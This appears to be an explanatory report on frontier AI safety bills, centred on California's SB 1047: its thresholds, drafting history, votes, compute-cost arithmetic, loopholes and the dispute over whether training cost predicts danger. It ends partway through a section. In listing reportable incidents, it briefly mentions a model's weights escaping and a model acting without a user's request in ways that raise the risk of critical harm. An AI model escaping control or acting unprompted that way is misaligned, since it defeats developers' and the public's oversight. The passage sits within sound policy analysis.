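# Frontier AI safety bills with training-cost thresholds: the design and political objections

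## What frontier AI safety bills are and what SB 1047 proposed

Frontier AI safety bills are proposed laws that put safety duties on the companies building the most capable general-purpose AI models. They usually set a threshold that officials can check, such as the money spent on training a model, the computation used to train it, or the company's yearly revenue. Developers above the threshold must guard against a narrow class of very severe harms and answer to the government for how they do it, while other developers have few or no duties. The best-known example is California's SB 1047 of 2024, which set its threshold at $100 million in training costs. It never became law, but legislators in California, New York, Illinois and Washington have since taken up the same problem, often with a different threshold.

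### Training compute and frontier models

An AI model of this kind is a huge set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that a computer uses to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A developer starts with random weights and runs the model on vast amounts of text and other data. After each batch, software adjusts the weights to make the model's predictions slightly more accurate. A single arithmetic operation by a computer is called a FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOPs in its training run.

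For language models, a common rule of thumb puts that total at about six operations for each weight and each token of text, a token being a word or part of one. A model with one trillion weights that trains on 17 trillion tokens therefore needs roughly

6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 10^26 FLOP.

That is a one followed by 26 zeros, and it is also the compute figure in SB 1047.

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. It is easy to confuse with computing speed, partly because SB 1047 used both. The April 2024 draft of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) set a threshold of 10^26 total operations for a model and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second for a "computing cluster" (a set of linked machines that can train AI). At full speed, a cluster of that capacity would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to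 reach 10^26 operations. Real training runs fall well short of the theoretical maximum, so they would take longer.

Compute appeals to lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before training begins and more of it has generally produced more capable models. How well it indicates how dangerous a model is remains much disputed.

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the most capable level of its time. Because that level keeps rising, a statute can't just list the models it covers, so each law sets its own definition. A model that meets the definition is called a covered model. The definition may use a cost threshold (money spent on training or on research and development), a compute threshold (total training operations), a revenue threshold (the developer's yearly revenue), or some combination. The final version of SB 1047 combined cost and compute.

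Anyone with access to a model's weights can train it further, usually at a small fraction of the original cost. This is called fine-tuning, and it produces a derivative model, a term that also covers unmodified copies and other modified versions. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. This makes bills harder to draft, because the company that paid for the original training may have no control over what later users do with the copies.

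### Which harms, and why the developer

The harms at issue are catastrophic ones, which the bills define by numbers of deaths or injuries or by damage in dollars. The term in SB 1047 was "critical harm". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), which analyzed the bill in June of that year, listed what it covered:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
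- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- harm on the same scale from a model acting autonomously, where the conduct would be a serious or violent felony if a human did it
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity

The April draft had covered autonomous conduct more broadly, including any violation of the Penal Code that caused at least $500 million in damage. The bill's definition excludes biased hiring software, copyright disputes and everyday fraud, though other laws may apply to them.

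Most law about dangerous tools applies to the person who misuses them, and someone who mounts a cyberattack with a chatbot's help is already committing a crime. The sponsors of frontier bills want to place duties on the developer as well. The incidents that SB 1047 would have required developers to report show part of the reasoning. They included the theft or escape of a model's weights, a critical failure of the controls around a model, and a model acting without a user's request in a way that raised the risk of critical harm. A rule aimed at users does little about a theft from the developer's servers, and when a model acts unprompted there may be no user to prosecute.

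The developer is also the only party that can test a model before anyone else has it, and it decides which safeguards the model ships with. Punishing an attacker after mass casualties is a poor substitute for testing and safeguards beforehand.

The committee opened its analysis with a letter from current and former employees of AI companies, who wrote that the companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. Many opponents of the bill would have preferred to regulate harmful uses of AI and leave the developers of general-purpose models largely alone.

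### SB 1047: author, sponsors and purpose

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. Its full name was the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. Senators Richard Roth and Henry Stern were coauthors by April, and Susan Rubio had joined them by August.

In California, a bill's "sponsor" is usually an outside organization that proposes the bill or campaigns for it. SB 1047 had three: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a San Francisco research nonprofit; Economic Security California Action, which works on economic policy; and Encode Justice, a youth-led group concerned with AI. The Assembly committee recorded opposition from trade associations including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress.

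Legislators explained the bill's purpose in its opening findings. They credited AI with potential benefits in medicine, wildfire forecasting and climate science, but warned that future systems without proper human control could create "novel threats to public safety and security", including weapons of mass destruction and offensive cyber tools. They also wanted to keep computing power available to academic researchers and startups, so the bill proposed CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster.

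In his office's press release *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, Senator Scott Wiener called the bill "light touch" and said it would write into law commitments that the largest AI companies had already made voluntarily. The release also included an endorsement from Geoffrey Hinton and noted the support of Yoshua Bengio, both of whom helped develop modern neural networks.

### What developers would have had to do

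The bill's wording changed a good deal between February and August, but the main provisions were fairly stable. A developer of a covered model would have had to:

- write a safety plan before training began, and follow it
- be able to shut down the training run, the model and any derivatives under its control
- test the model for the ability to cause critical harm before using or releasing it, and hold it back if an unreasonable risk remained
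- undergo a yearly audit by an outside auditor
- report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of learning of them
- leave employees free to report violations, without retaliation
- answer to the attorney general, who could sue to enforce all this

SB 1047 centered on a safety plan, or "safety and security protocol". The developer would specify the tests it planned to run, the conditions for ordering a shutdown, and the procedure for changing the plan. Senior staff would have to take responsibility for compliance, and the developer would review the plan every year. Under the bill as it stood in late August, developers would have had to submit these plans to the attorney general, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024).

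The drafts of SB 1047 differed most in how sure a developer had to be about a model's safety. Under the April draft, a developer could make a "positive safety determination" by certifying, under penalty of perjury, that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability. This exempted the developer from most of the other duties. The Assembly committee's amendments in June removed that exemption, and by then the safety plan had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk. The version that the legislature finally passed required developers to take "reasonable care", as Bloomberg Law's *California Passes AI Safety Bill That Divided Tech Leaders* (2024) reports. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard in negligence law, but lawyers and developers disagreed about how much it would require under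 the bill.

The June version of the bill would have let the attorney general seek penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for any later one. For a model that cost $100 million by that measure, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also have asked a court to order a full shutdown or award damages to injured people, but only if there was harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

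SB 1047 would have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model, ask about the customer's business purpose, assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, and keep the records for seven years. Banks follow similar "know your customer" rules. The companies would also have needed the ability to cut off the computing power used for such a training run.

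The June text also proposed a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, under a five-member Board of Frontier Models with seats for the open-source community, the AI industry and academia. The division would accredit auditors, publish anonymized safety reports and, from 2027, update the compute figure in the definition of a covered model. The committee stressed that only the legislature could change the $100 million training-cost threshold. It also said the bill targeted models so advanced that none were yet known to exist.

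### The votes

A California bill has to pass both houses in the same form. The Senate passed SB 1047 first, by 32–1, and Assembly members then amended it. The Assembly passed the amended bill 48–16 on 28 August 2024, according to the official record, the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024).

Sources still give other figures for the same vote. The Los Angeles Times reported 41–9. KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’* gives 41–9 in a photo caption and 41–16 in the story below it, and Wiener's office announced 49–15. The Assembly held only one floor vote on SB 1047 that day, so these must be different counts of it. An ordinary bill needs 41 ayes in the 80-seat Assembly, and my best guess is that 41–9 was the count when the bill reached that mark, with other members still to vote.

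The 49–15 count and the official 48–16 count both total 64 votes, so one member switching from aye to no would explain the difference. Both explanations are inferences, and 48–16 is the figure to use.

The vote crossed party lines, with two Republicans, Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron, voting for the bill and seven Democrats voting against it. Seventy-seven members had answered the roll call that morning, so a fair number did not vote on the bill.

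The Senate approved the amended bill on 29 August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom had until 30 September to act on it (Morgan Lewis, 2024). He vetoed it on 29 September, objecting mainly to its criteria for which models to cover.

### The bills that followed

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) reports that it became law before New York's RAISE Act, after legislators traded away some safety and liability provisions. Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires large developers to write risk-mitigation frameworks and undergo independent audits every year, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026).

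In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), whose duties vary with the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

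California legislators introduced more frontier AI bills when their new session opened in December 2026. AB 1, the ASSURE Act, comes from Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee that amended SB 1047 in June 2024. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, treats it as an extension of SB 53. He calls SB 27, Senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act, "a lot more aggressive". That bill would limit the computing power that developers may devote to AI research and development.

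For pending bills, the date in the table is that of introduction; for the others, it is that of the governor's decision.

| Bill | Date | Status | Type of threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047 (California) | 29 September 2024 | Veto | Training cost and compute |
| SB 53 (California) | 29 September 2025 | Law | Compute and revenue |
| RAISE Act (New York) | December 2025 | Law | Training cost and compute at first; compute and revenue after amendment |
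| SB 315 (Illinois) | 6 July 2026 | Law | Developer size |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | 23 July 2026 | Pending | Developer size, in tiers |
| AB 1 (California) | 7 December 2026 | Pending | Frontier developers |
| SB 27 (California) | 7 December 2026 | Pending | Frontier developers |

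## How a training-cost threshold works

A law with a cost threshold has to set an amount and specify which spending counts, at what prices, on what date and by whose estimate. SB 1047 specified most of this in a few lines but left some gaps.

### The definition in the final bill

Under the text that the California Legislature sent to Governor Newsom, a newly trained model would have been a covered model, at least until the end of 2026, if it met two conditions:

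- training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations
- that much computing power would cost more than $100 million at "the average market prices of cloud compute at the start of training"

Cloud compute is computing power rented from a data center operator, usually by the hour for each chip. The bill applied the rental price to every developer, including companies that own their chips, so a company that bought hardware at a discount or booked the expense favorably would have had to make the same calculation as one that rented. In June 2024 the drafters had also tied the bill's penalties to market prices for compute. Mowshowitz (2024), in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, welcomed that change as a guard against "Hollywood accounting", the creative bookkeeping film studios are known for.

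The developer had to make a reasonable estimate of the training cost. The definition didn't require the state to approve it, so a dispute would probably have reached a court only if the attorney general sued. The developer also had to make the estimate before training began, when the size and length of the run were still forecasts, because several duties, including the safety plan, already applied by then.

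From January 2026, the dollar amounts would have risen every year with California's consumer price index. At 3 percent inflation, five adjustments would take $100 million to about $116 million. The index measures the prices of what households buy, so it has little to do with the price of computing.

In August the drafters dropped the Frontier Model Division and gave its power to update the compute figure to the state's Government Operations Agency. The Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve any change, and if the agency adopted no regulation, 10^26 would have stayed in force. The agency still could not have changed the dollar amounts, as the law firm Covington notes in *California Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2024).

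The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wanted the compute figure to be adjustable because it could prove too high or too low. Better data and model designs might make a model trained with 10^25 operations dangerous. Or models trained with 10^26 operations might prove harmless, and paperwork about them would overwhelm the regulator. The committee also recognized that a dangerous 10^26 model might eventually cost less than $100 million to train, and it left that problem to future legislation.

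### The test for fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning a covered model heavily enough in effect creates a new one. SB 1047 treated anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, as the developer of a new covered model, with a developer's duties. The cost was calculated at market prices when the fine-tuning began.

The compute figure of 3 × 10^25 operations is very high for fine-tuning, since a small amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behavior while staying far below it. The committee compared GPT-4's training data, about 13 trillion tokens according to leaked specifications, with the 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples after which OpenAI says its models start to behave differently. It estimated that those examples contain roughly 200,000 tokens, or about one part in 65 million of the original data.

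In August, amendments to SB 1047 added a $10 million floor for fine-tuning. Nathan Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, called the floor "permanent" in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* because no agency could change it. At 2024 prices the floor would have made no difference, since the compute threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations cost well over $10 million to reach. But if the agency had later cut that threshold sharply, the floor would still have kept people doing small fine-tuning runs free of duties.

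The August wording has a flaw. It added the $10 million condition to the definition of a derivative too, so that a fine-tuned derivative was a copy that had received no more than 3 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning *at a cost of more than $10 million*. Read literally, this means a copy fine-tuned for $50,000 is neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the old one. The June version had no dollar figure in that clause, and the addition looks like a drafting slip. In Covington's summary, by contrast, fine-tuned derivatives need at least 3 × 10^25 operations. Whether a cheaply fine-tuned copy counts as a derivative matters most to developers of open-weight models.

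### How the cost threshold got into the bill

SB 1047 had no cost threshold when it passed the Senate. The main versions compare as follows:

| Version (2024) | New model | Fine-tuned model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April | More than 10^26 operations, *or* similar expected performance | No separate test |
| Early June | More than 10^26 operations *and* more than $100 million | More than 25 percent of the original model's training compute |
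| Mid-June and July | Same, but a state body may change the compute figure from 2027 | At least 3 × 10^25 operations |
| August (final) | Same | At least 3 × 10^25 operations *and* more than $10 million |

The performance test in the April draft covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. It was meant to account for better training methods, which let developers reach the same performance with less compute. The test would have been awkward to apply, because a developer would have had to predict its model's benchmark scores before training and compare them with those of a hypothetical model from 2024.

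Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'* reports that Senator Wiener announced the cost threshold at a town hall, in response to critics who said the bill would hurt smaller developers and open-source projects. The bill's opponents by then included the AI Alliance, a group backed by Meta and IBM, and partners at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Wiener said the bill was meant for the "absolute largest models" and that "we're not looking to cover startups". Ari Kagan, who spoke for one of the sponsors, said the bill targeted a very small number of companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

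Stating the threshold in dollars made that promise easy to understand. Few people have a sense of how much computing 10^26 operations is, but a company that can spend $100 million on one training run is clearly large.

Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, thought the change severely weakened it by removing the performance test and replacing "or" with "and". Mowshowitz also argued that small developers hadn't needed the help, because the bill already exempted models that lagged behind the frontier, an exemption the committee later removed. Mowshowitz saw the main benefit as rhetorical, since nobody could now plausibly claim that the bill applied to academics or small businesses.

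The early June text priced compute "at the time of training", which is ambiguous for a run that lasts months. By the committee hearing on 18 June, the drafters had made the test more practical by using prices at the start of training. They added a dollar figure to the fine-tuning test last. A July summary of the bill by the law firm Orrick (2024) still gives only the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for that test.

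### Turning operations into dollars

The cost of a training run follows from four numbers:

cost = operations ÷ (chip speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Chip speed is the rated maximum in operations per second. Utilization is the share of that maximum that goes into useful work. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. The 3,600 converts seconds to hours.

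In an illustrative case, a chip that can perform 10^15 operations per second runs at 40 percent utilization and rents for $2 an hour. It completes 1.44 × 10^18 useful operations an hour, so training a model with 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million, which is enough for the model to be covered.

If a newer chip is 2.5 times as fast and rents for $3 an hour, the same run takes about 28 million chip-hours and costs about $83 million. The amount of computing is the same and the model may be identical, but SB 1047 no longer applies.

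*What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024) estimated the cost of a training run of 10^26 operations in March 2024, before the bill had a cost threshold. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, calculated $69 million on Nvidia's H100, then the company's latest chip, and $119 million on the older A100. A 50 percent allowance for bugs and failures raised the H100 figure to $104 million. Depending on the chip and the allowance, the run could already cost less or more than $100 million.

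Part of the difference came from the number format. An H100 is rated at about 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with the less precise 8-bit numbers that Clark assumed. SB 1047 counted operations the same way in either format, so switching to 8-bit numbers could roughly halve the cost without changing the operation count.

### The same sum at 2026 prices

Rental prices in late 2026 were higher than Clark's $2. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a mid-October price of $2.74 an hour from an index of actual transactions and a median advertised rate of $3.53. For Nvidia's newer B200, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives an "implied" price of $9.52 in late November. The table below applies these prices to a run of 10^26 operations, using approximate rated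 speeds and the same illustrative 40 percent utilization.

| Chip and number format | Price per chip-hour | Chip-hours | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100, 16-bit | $2.74 (transactions) | 69 million | $190 million |
| H100, 16-bit | $3.53 (advertised) | 69 million | $245 million |
| H100, 8-bit | $2.74 (transactions) | 35 million | $95 million |
| H100, 8-bit | $3.53 (advertised) | 35 million | $123 million |
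| B200, 16-bit | $9.52 (implied) | 31 million | $294 million |
| B200, 8-bit | $9.52 (implied) | 15 million | $147 million |

On H100s using 8-bit numbers, the run costs less than $100 million at the transaction price but more than that at the advertised price for the same week. A developer could reasonably defend either figure, and one that wanted to avoid the bill would pick the lower.

At the prices in the B200 rows, the newer chip makes the run more expensive, whereas in the illustrative example it made the run cheaper. However, an implied price may not be comparable with a transaction index. Prices can also reverse quickly. At the end of November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden oversupply.

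Contract length matters even more than the choice of index. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared data center companies' disclosures about their deals and found that customers with contracts of five years or longer pay between a quarter and just under half of the short-term price. If the same held for the B200, the $294 million run in the table would cost between $73 million and $147 million. SB 1047 referred to "average market prices" without specifying a contract length.

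It isn't clear that anyone could calculate a reliable average price for compute. In August 2026 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator, published a *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* because several exchanges want to offer futures based on compute prices. *Great Question. Let's Break It Down* (Larsen, Littman and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the commission's preliminary view that private deals between two parties, whose terms stay secret, account for most of the value in the market, and that some published price series rely partly on rates cloud providers set themselves. The commission asks whether a provider could manipulate an index by changing its posted rate, and whether any existing series is reliable enough to settle a contract.

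Estimates of the market price of cloud compute did not have to be as precise for SB 1047 as they do for a futures market. A developer spending $400 million on training would be over the bill's $100 million threshold even if its estimate were off by 20 percent. But the largest cloud providers also develop frontier models, so some of the companies that would have had to estimate the market price also help to set it.

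### What "and" does as computing gets cheaper

Because a model had to pass both thresholds, the stricter one always decided. The smallest run that SB 1047 would have covered was

the larger of 10^26 operations and ($100 million ÷ price per operation).

The two are equal when 10^18 operations cost exactly $1. Above that price the compute threshold decides, and below it the cost threshold takes over. Leaving inflation aside:

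| Price of 10^18 operations | Cost of 10^26 operations | Smallest covered run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $2.00 | $200 million | 10^26 operations |
| $1.00 | $100 million | 10^26 operations |
| $0.50 | $50 million | 2 × 10^26 operations |
| $0.10 | $10 million | 10^27 operations |

A fixed compute threshold alone would always cover a run of 10^26 operations, but as the price of that run fell from $200 million to $10 million in the table, the law would gradually reach smaller companies. A fixed cost threshold excludes companies that spend less, but it leaves larger and larger models uncovered as compute prices fall. Joining the two with "and" protects small companies at every price but leaves the larger models uncovered, whereas "or" would have covered those models and also reached small companies.

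Better training methods add to the drift, because they produce more capability from each operation. The April draft's performance test would have offset this. The final bill had nothing comparable, which is why Mowshowitz wrote that the law would now weaken over time, whereas the earlier version would have strengthened.

The word "and" between the compute and cost tests also meant that the agency's power over the definition was mostly a power to narrow the law. Suppose that in 2027 it had concluded that models trained with 10^25 operations were dangerous and lowered the compute figure to match. At $1 for 10^18 operations, such a model would cost $10 million to train, so it would have remained uncovered because it fell below the $100 million cost threshold. Lowering the compute figure could only have added models that cost more than that threshold, while raising it far enough would always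 have removed some models.

In June 2024 Mowshowitz expected the cost of 10^26 operations to fall below $100 million that year. Whether it did depends on the number format, since Clark's 8-bit estimate was already below $100 million and the 16-bit figure was still well above it in late 2026. Computing gets cheaper in the long run, but the H100 prices above show that the decline can stall for years when demand exceeds supply.

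Spending on frontier models has risen fast. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier et al., 2024) covers 45 models that ranked among the top ten in training compute when they were released. It calculates each model's training cost as the cost of energy plus a share of the purchase price of the chips, servers and networking equipment, based on how much of the hardware's working life the training run used. By this measure, the cost of the most compute-intensive models had grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016, and GPT-4 cost roughly $40 million. At the same growth rate, a $40 million run would cost $96 million a year later and $230 million the year after that.

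If spending keeps growing at close to that rate, the leading developers will stay far above $100 million however cheap computing becomes. The models that fall below the threshold will come from followers, who reach last year's level for less money. Mowshowitz made the same point in defending the bill, arguing that whatever $100 million can buy in 2026, somebody else has probably already trained something bigger. That is reassuring only if the existence of a larger model means the smaller one is safe, which depends on how well training cost predicts danger.

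### What the cost figure leaves out

SB 1047 would have counted only the cost of the computing power used to train a model, and developers spend far more than that. The *Report on Frontier Model Training* estimates that renting the hardware for GPT-4's final training run would have cost about $60 million on a long commitment, which is similar to what the bill would have counted. It estimates the model's total cost at about half a billion dollars.

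A narrow definition is easier to apply, since nobody has to decide how much of an engineer's salary belongs to which model. But it also gives a developer close to the line several ways to stay under it:

- Staff costs don't count. For several leading models, Cottier and colleagues put them at 29 to 49 percent of development costs. A developer can hire engineers to make training more efficient, and raising utilization from 40 to 50 percent turns a $120 million run into a $96 million one.
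- Data costs don't count either, whether the developer licenses text from publishers or pays experts to write it. Better data can replace some of the compute.
- Failed runs are unclear. Clark's allowance for them added $35 million to a $69 million run. If a run crashes and the developer starts again, the developer can argue that the abandoned attempt did not train the final model.
- Synthetic data is text that another model has generated for use in training. Producing it can take a great deal of compute, but that compute runs the older model and doesn't train the new one. Distillation works in the same way: the expensive model comes first, and a cheaper one learns from its outputs. A developer can move spending into this stage and keep the training run itself small.
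- Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well, usually follows the main run. SB 1047 defined fine-tuning as further training of a model that was *already covered*. If the main run cost $90 million, another $60 million of reinforcement learning would not count as fine-tuning, and the developer could treat the two stages as separate. The attorney general could reply that the model was "trained using" $150 million of compute. That fits the words better, but the definition had no explicit rule for adding stages together.
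- Owned chips leave room for choice even though the bill priced them as if rented. An owner has no invoice to start from and must pick a comparable rental price, and a chip that a company designs for itself and never rents out has no market price at all.

A developer could also split the work with another company. One spends $60 million training a model and releases it, and the other spends another $60 million training it further. The first run doesn't produce a covered model, so the second isn't fine-tuning one, and neither company alone has spent $100 million. The August amendments clarified a related case: when someone fine-tunes a covered model that others have already modified, only that person's own fine-tuning counts toward the threshold. Calvin wrote that ordinary common-law principles would stop people from coordinating split runs to evade the rule, but no court ever tested this.

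None of these methods would hide a $500 million run from an attentive attorney general. They matter most for a developer whose honest estimate is between $100 million and perhaps $200 million. Mowshowitz had little sympathy for companies that go past 10^26 operations and then complain about having to leave a margin. Synthetic data and reinforcement learning are more serious gaps, because a developer can keep spending more on them without enlarging the main training run.

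Evidence about a training run would also have depended on who owned the chips. Under the bill's "know your customer" rules, a cloud company would have known about a large run on chips it rented out. If a developer used its own chips, no cloud company would have known about the run, and the bill did not require the developer to tell the state if it concluded that the run cost $95 million.

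## Whether training cost is a good measure of danger

A cost threshold protects the public only if the expensive models are the dangerous ones. In his September 2024 veto message, California Governor Newsom argued that a law limited to the most expensive models could give people "a false sense of security". He warned that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous".

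### The argument in the veto message

The message is short and gives no example of a dangerous small model. A stronger version of the argument is that training cost doesn't show what a model can do, who can use it or what safeguards surround it, and two models that cost the same to train can differ in all of these. The cost of training a model with any given ability also falls over time, so a threshold that covers the dangerous models in one year misses equally dangerous ones a few years later. On this argument, officials will also tend to treat the list of covered models as the list of dangerous ones. They will assign their few technical staff to check those models, and a risky biology model from a small laboratory will get less attention than it would have without the law.

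Newsom's argument depends mostly on the assumption that a partial law would make officials or the public careless, and he offered no evidence for it. Without that assumption, the argument shows only that SB 1047 did too little, and a law that covers large models but misses small ones still does more than a law that covers neither.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same figure of 10^26 operations. The law's text, recorded in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), states that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. So Newsom accepted a size threshold once the law stated its limits and imposed lighter duties. In his veto message, Newsom also objected that SB 1047 ignored where a system is deployed, which is a separate argument.

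The phrase "smaller, specialized models" covers two kinds of model that need different remedies. A lower threshold can bring in small general-purpose models, but under SB 53 it would still miss specialized ones, because that law applies only to "foundation models", which are trained on broad data and suit a wide range of tasks. A model trained only on protein sequences falls outside the law however much compute it uses.

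### Missing dangerous models and catching harmless ones

Any threshold will miss some dangerous models and catch some harmless ones. Specialized biology tools generally need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024). A single threshold of 10^26 operations would miss nearly all of them, even if some could help someone make a weapon. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 for most models and a lower one, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

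Even the special threshold for models trained mainly on biological data was easy to avoid. Hooker (2024) points out in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that a developer could keep biological data below half of the training set, so that only the general threshold applied. Galactica-120B, a model trained on scientific material, had some biological abilities and would probably have avoided the special threshold in this way. Hooker doesn't argue that Galactica was dangerous, but a dangerous model could avoid the threshold in the same way.

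The same threshold also covered xTrimoPGLM, a protein model that exceeded 10^23 operations by a factor of six, though Hooker saw no sign that it was riskier than its predecessors. Among general-purpose models, each added language takes more compute, so a developer could cross the line by supporting more languages without making the model any better at hacking or weapons design. The trade group Chamber of Progress has warned that tests based on compute costs could be overinclusive, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law*.

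These errors have very different costs. When a law misses a dangerous model, nobody has a duty to test it. When it catches a harmless one, the developer pays for tests and paperwork. Covering a model is worthwhile when

chance of the harm × size of the harm × share the duties would prevent > cost of complying.

Suppose a law's duties would prevent a fifth of a $500 million harm, the damage figure in SB 1047. If complying costs $2 million, coverage pays off once the chance of the harm exceeds 2 percent. If complying costs $100,000, coverage pays off once the chance exceeds 0.1 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, but the right threshold depends on the duties behind it in the same way. Heim and Koessler also conclude that stricter requirements call for a higher threshold.

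### How cheap models become capable

Researchers keep finding model designs and training methods that need fewer operations for the same result. If efficiency doubles every year, an ability that took 10^26 operations in 2024 will take 2.5 × 10^25 in 2026. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the number of operations a dollar buys on AI chips doubles about every 2.1 years. Together, these trends would cut the cost of that ability from $100 million to about $13 million in two years. The price trend can reverse for a while, as rental prices did in late 2026, but the efficiency trend doesn't depend on chip prices.

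Hooker's evidence comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models. Over two years, the average score of the best models with up to 13 billion weights rose from about 39 to 77 percent. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion weights, easily beat Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion.

The number of weights exaggerates the gap in compute, because small models often train on far more text. Llama-3 8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion. Estimated at six operations per weight per token, training took roughly 7 × 10^23 operations for Llama and 4 × 10^24 for Falcon. Llama therefore used about a fifth of Falcon's compute, although it has only about a twentieth of the weights. A fivefold difference in compute is still large for a law to ignore, though the leaderboard measured general knowledge and reasoning rather than the ability to cause mass casualties.

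A distilled model can be capable yet cost little to train, because most of the money was spent training the larger model it learned from. Supporters of thresholds can reply that if the law covers the larger model, its developer will already have tested for abilities the smaller one might acquire, giving the authorities some warning. This argument works well when the same company makes both models, but less well when a competitor collects the larger model's outputs through ordinary customer accounts, since the competitor may leave out the original safeguards and has no legal duties of its own.

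After training, a model can use more computing to write out long chains of reasoning, make many attempts at a problem or work with other models, and its training cost includes none of this. Suppose a model solves a certain task 5 percent of the time. With 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 percent. The user still has to recognize the success, which is easy when a program either runs or fails, and much harder when every attempt requires a laboratory experiment. Extra computing at the time of use should therefore raise the risk of cyberattacks sooner than the risk of biological weapons.

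Both 2024 papers cite an estimate that improvements made after the main training run can be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. By that estimate, a model trained with 10^25 operations could perform like one trained with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, and the top of that range is above the SB 1047 threshold. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could allow for this with a roughly tenfold safety margin.

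**Specialized training data.** Carefully chosen data can substitute for compute, and a model that learns only one subject needs less of both. Compute is also a worse guide to a model's ability in specialized fields. Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds for general-purpose models, are unsure whether such thresholds make sense in biology, where data quality matters much more and few studies have measured how ability grows with compute.

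### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The best-known example of a cheap, capable model is V3, a general-purpose model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. It did about as well as leading American models on many benchmarks. DeepSeek reported a training cost of $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. A month later it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and investors sold Nvidia shares because they thought AI would need fewer chips.

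The $5.6 million figure covered only the official training of V3. DeepSeek stated that the figure excluded earlier research and trial runs. It also excluded salaries, the purchase of the chips and the later work on R1. Critics were right that nobody could build a company like DeepSeek for that amount.

But those omissions hardly matter for a cost threshold, because SB 1047 would have left out most of the same things. DeepSeek's figure is therefore close to the one the bill would have used, and it is about one-eighteenth of the bill's $100 million threshold. V3's training compute was also about a thirtieth of the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. The model uses about 37 billion of its weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to roughly 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

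The episode shows that a model near the 2024 frontier could fall far below both thresholds. V3's benchmark scores don't show whether it could have helped anyone cause mass casualties. Models have advanced so much since then that V3 is a poor guide to what $5.6 million buys in 2026.

### Hooker against Heim and Koessler

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, concluded that compute thresholds in their existing form were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker's essay makes three complaints beyond the mechanisms above:

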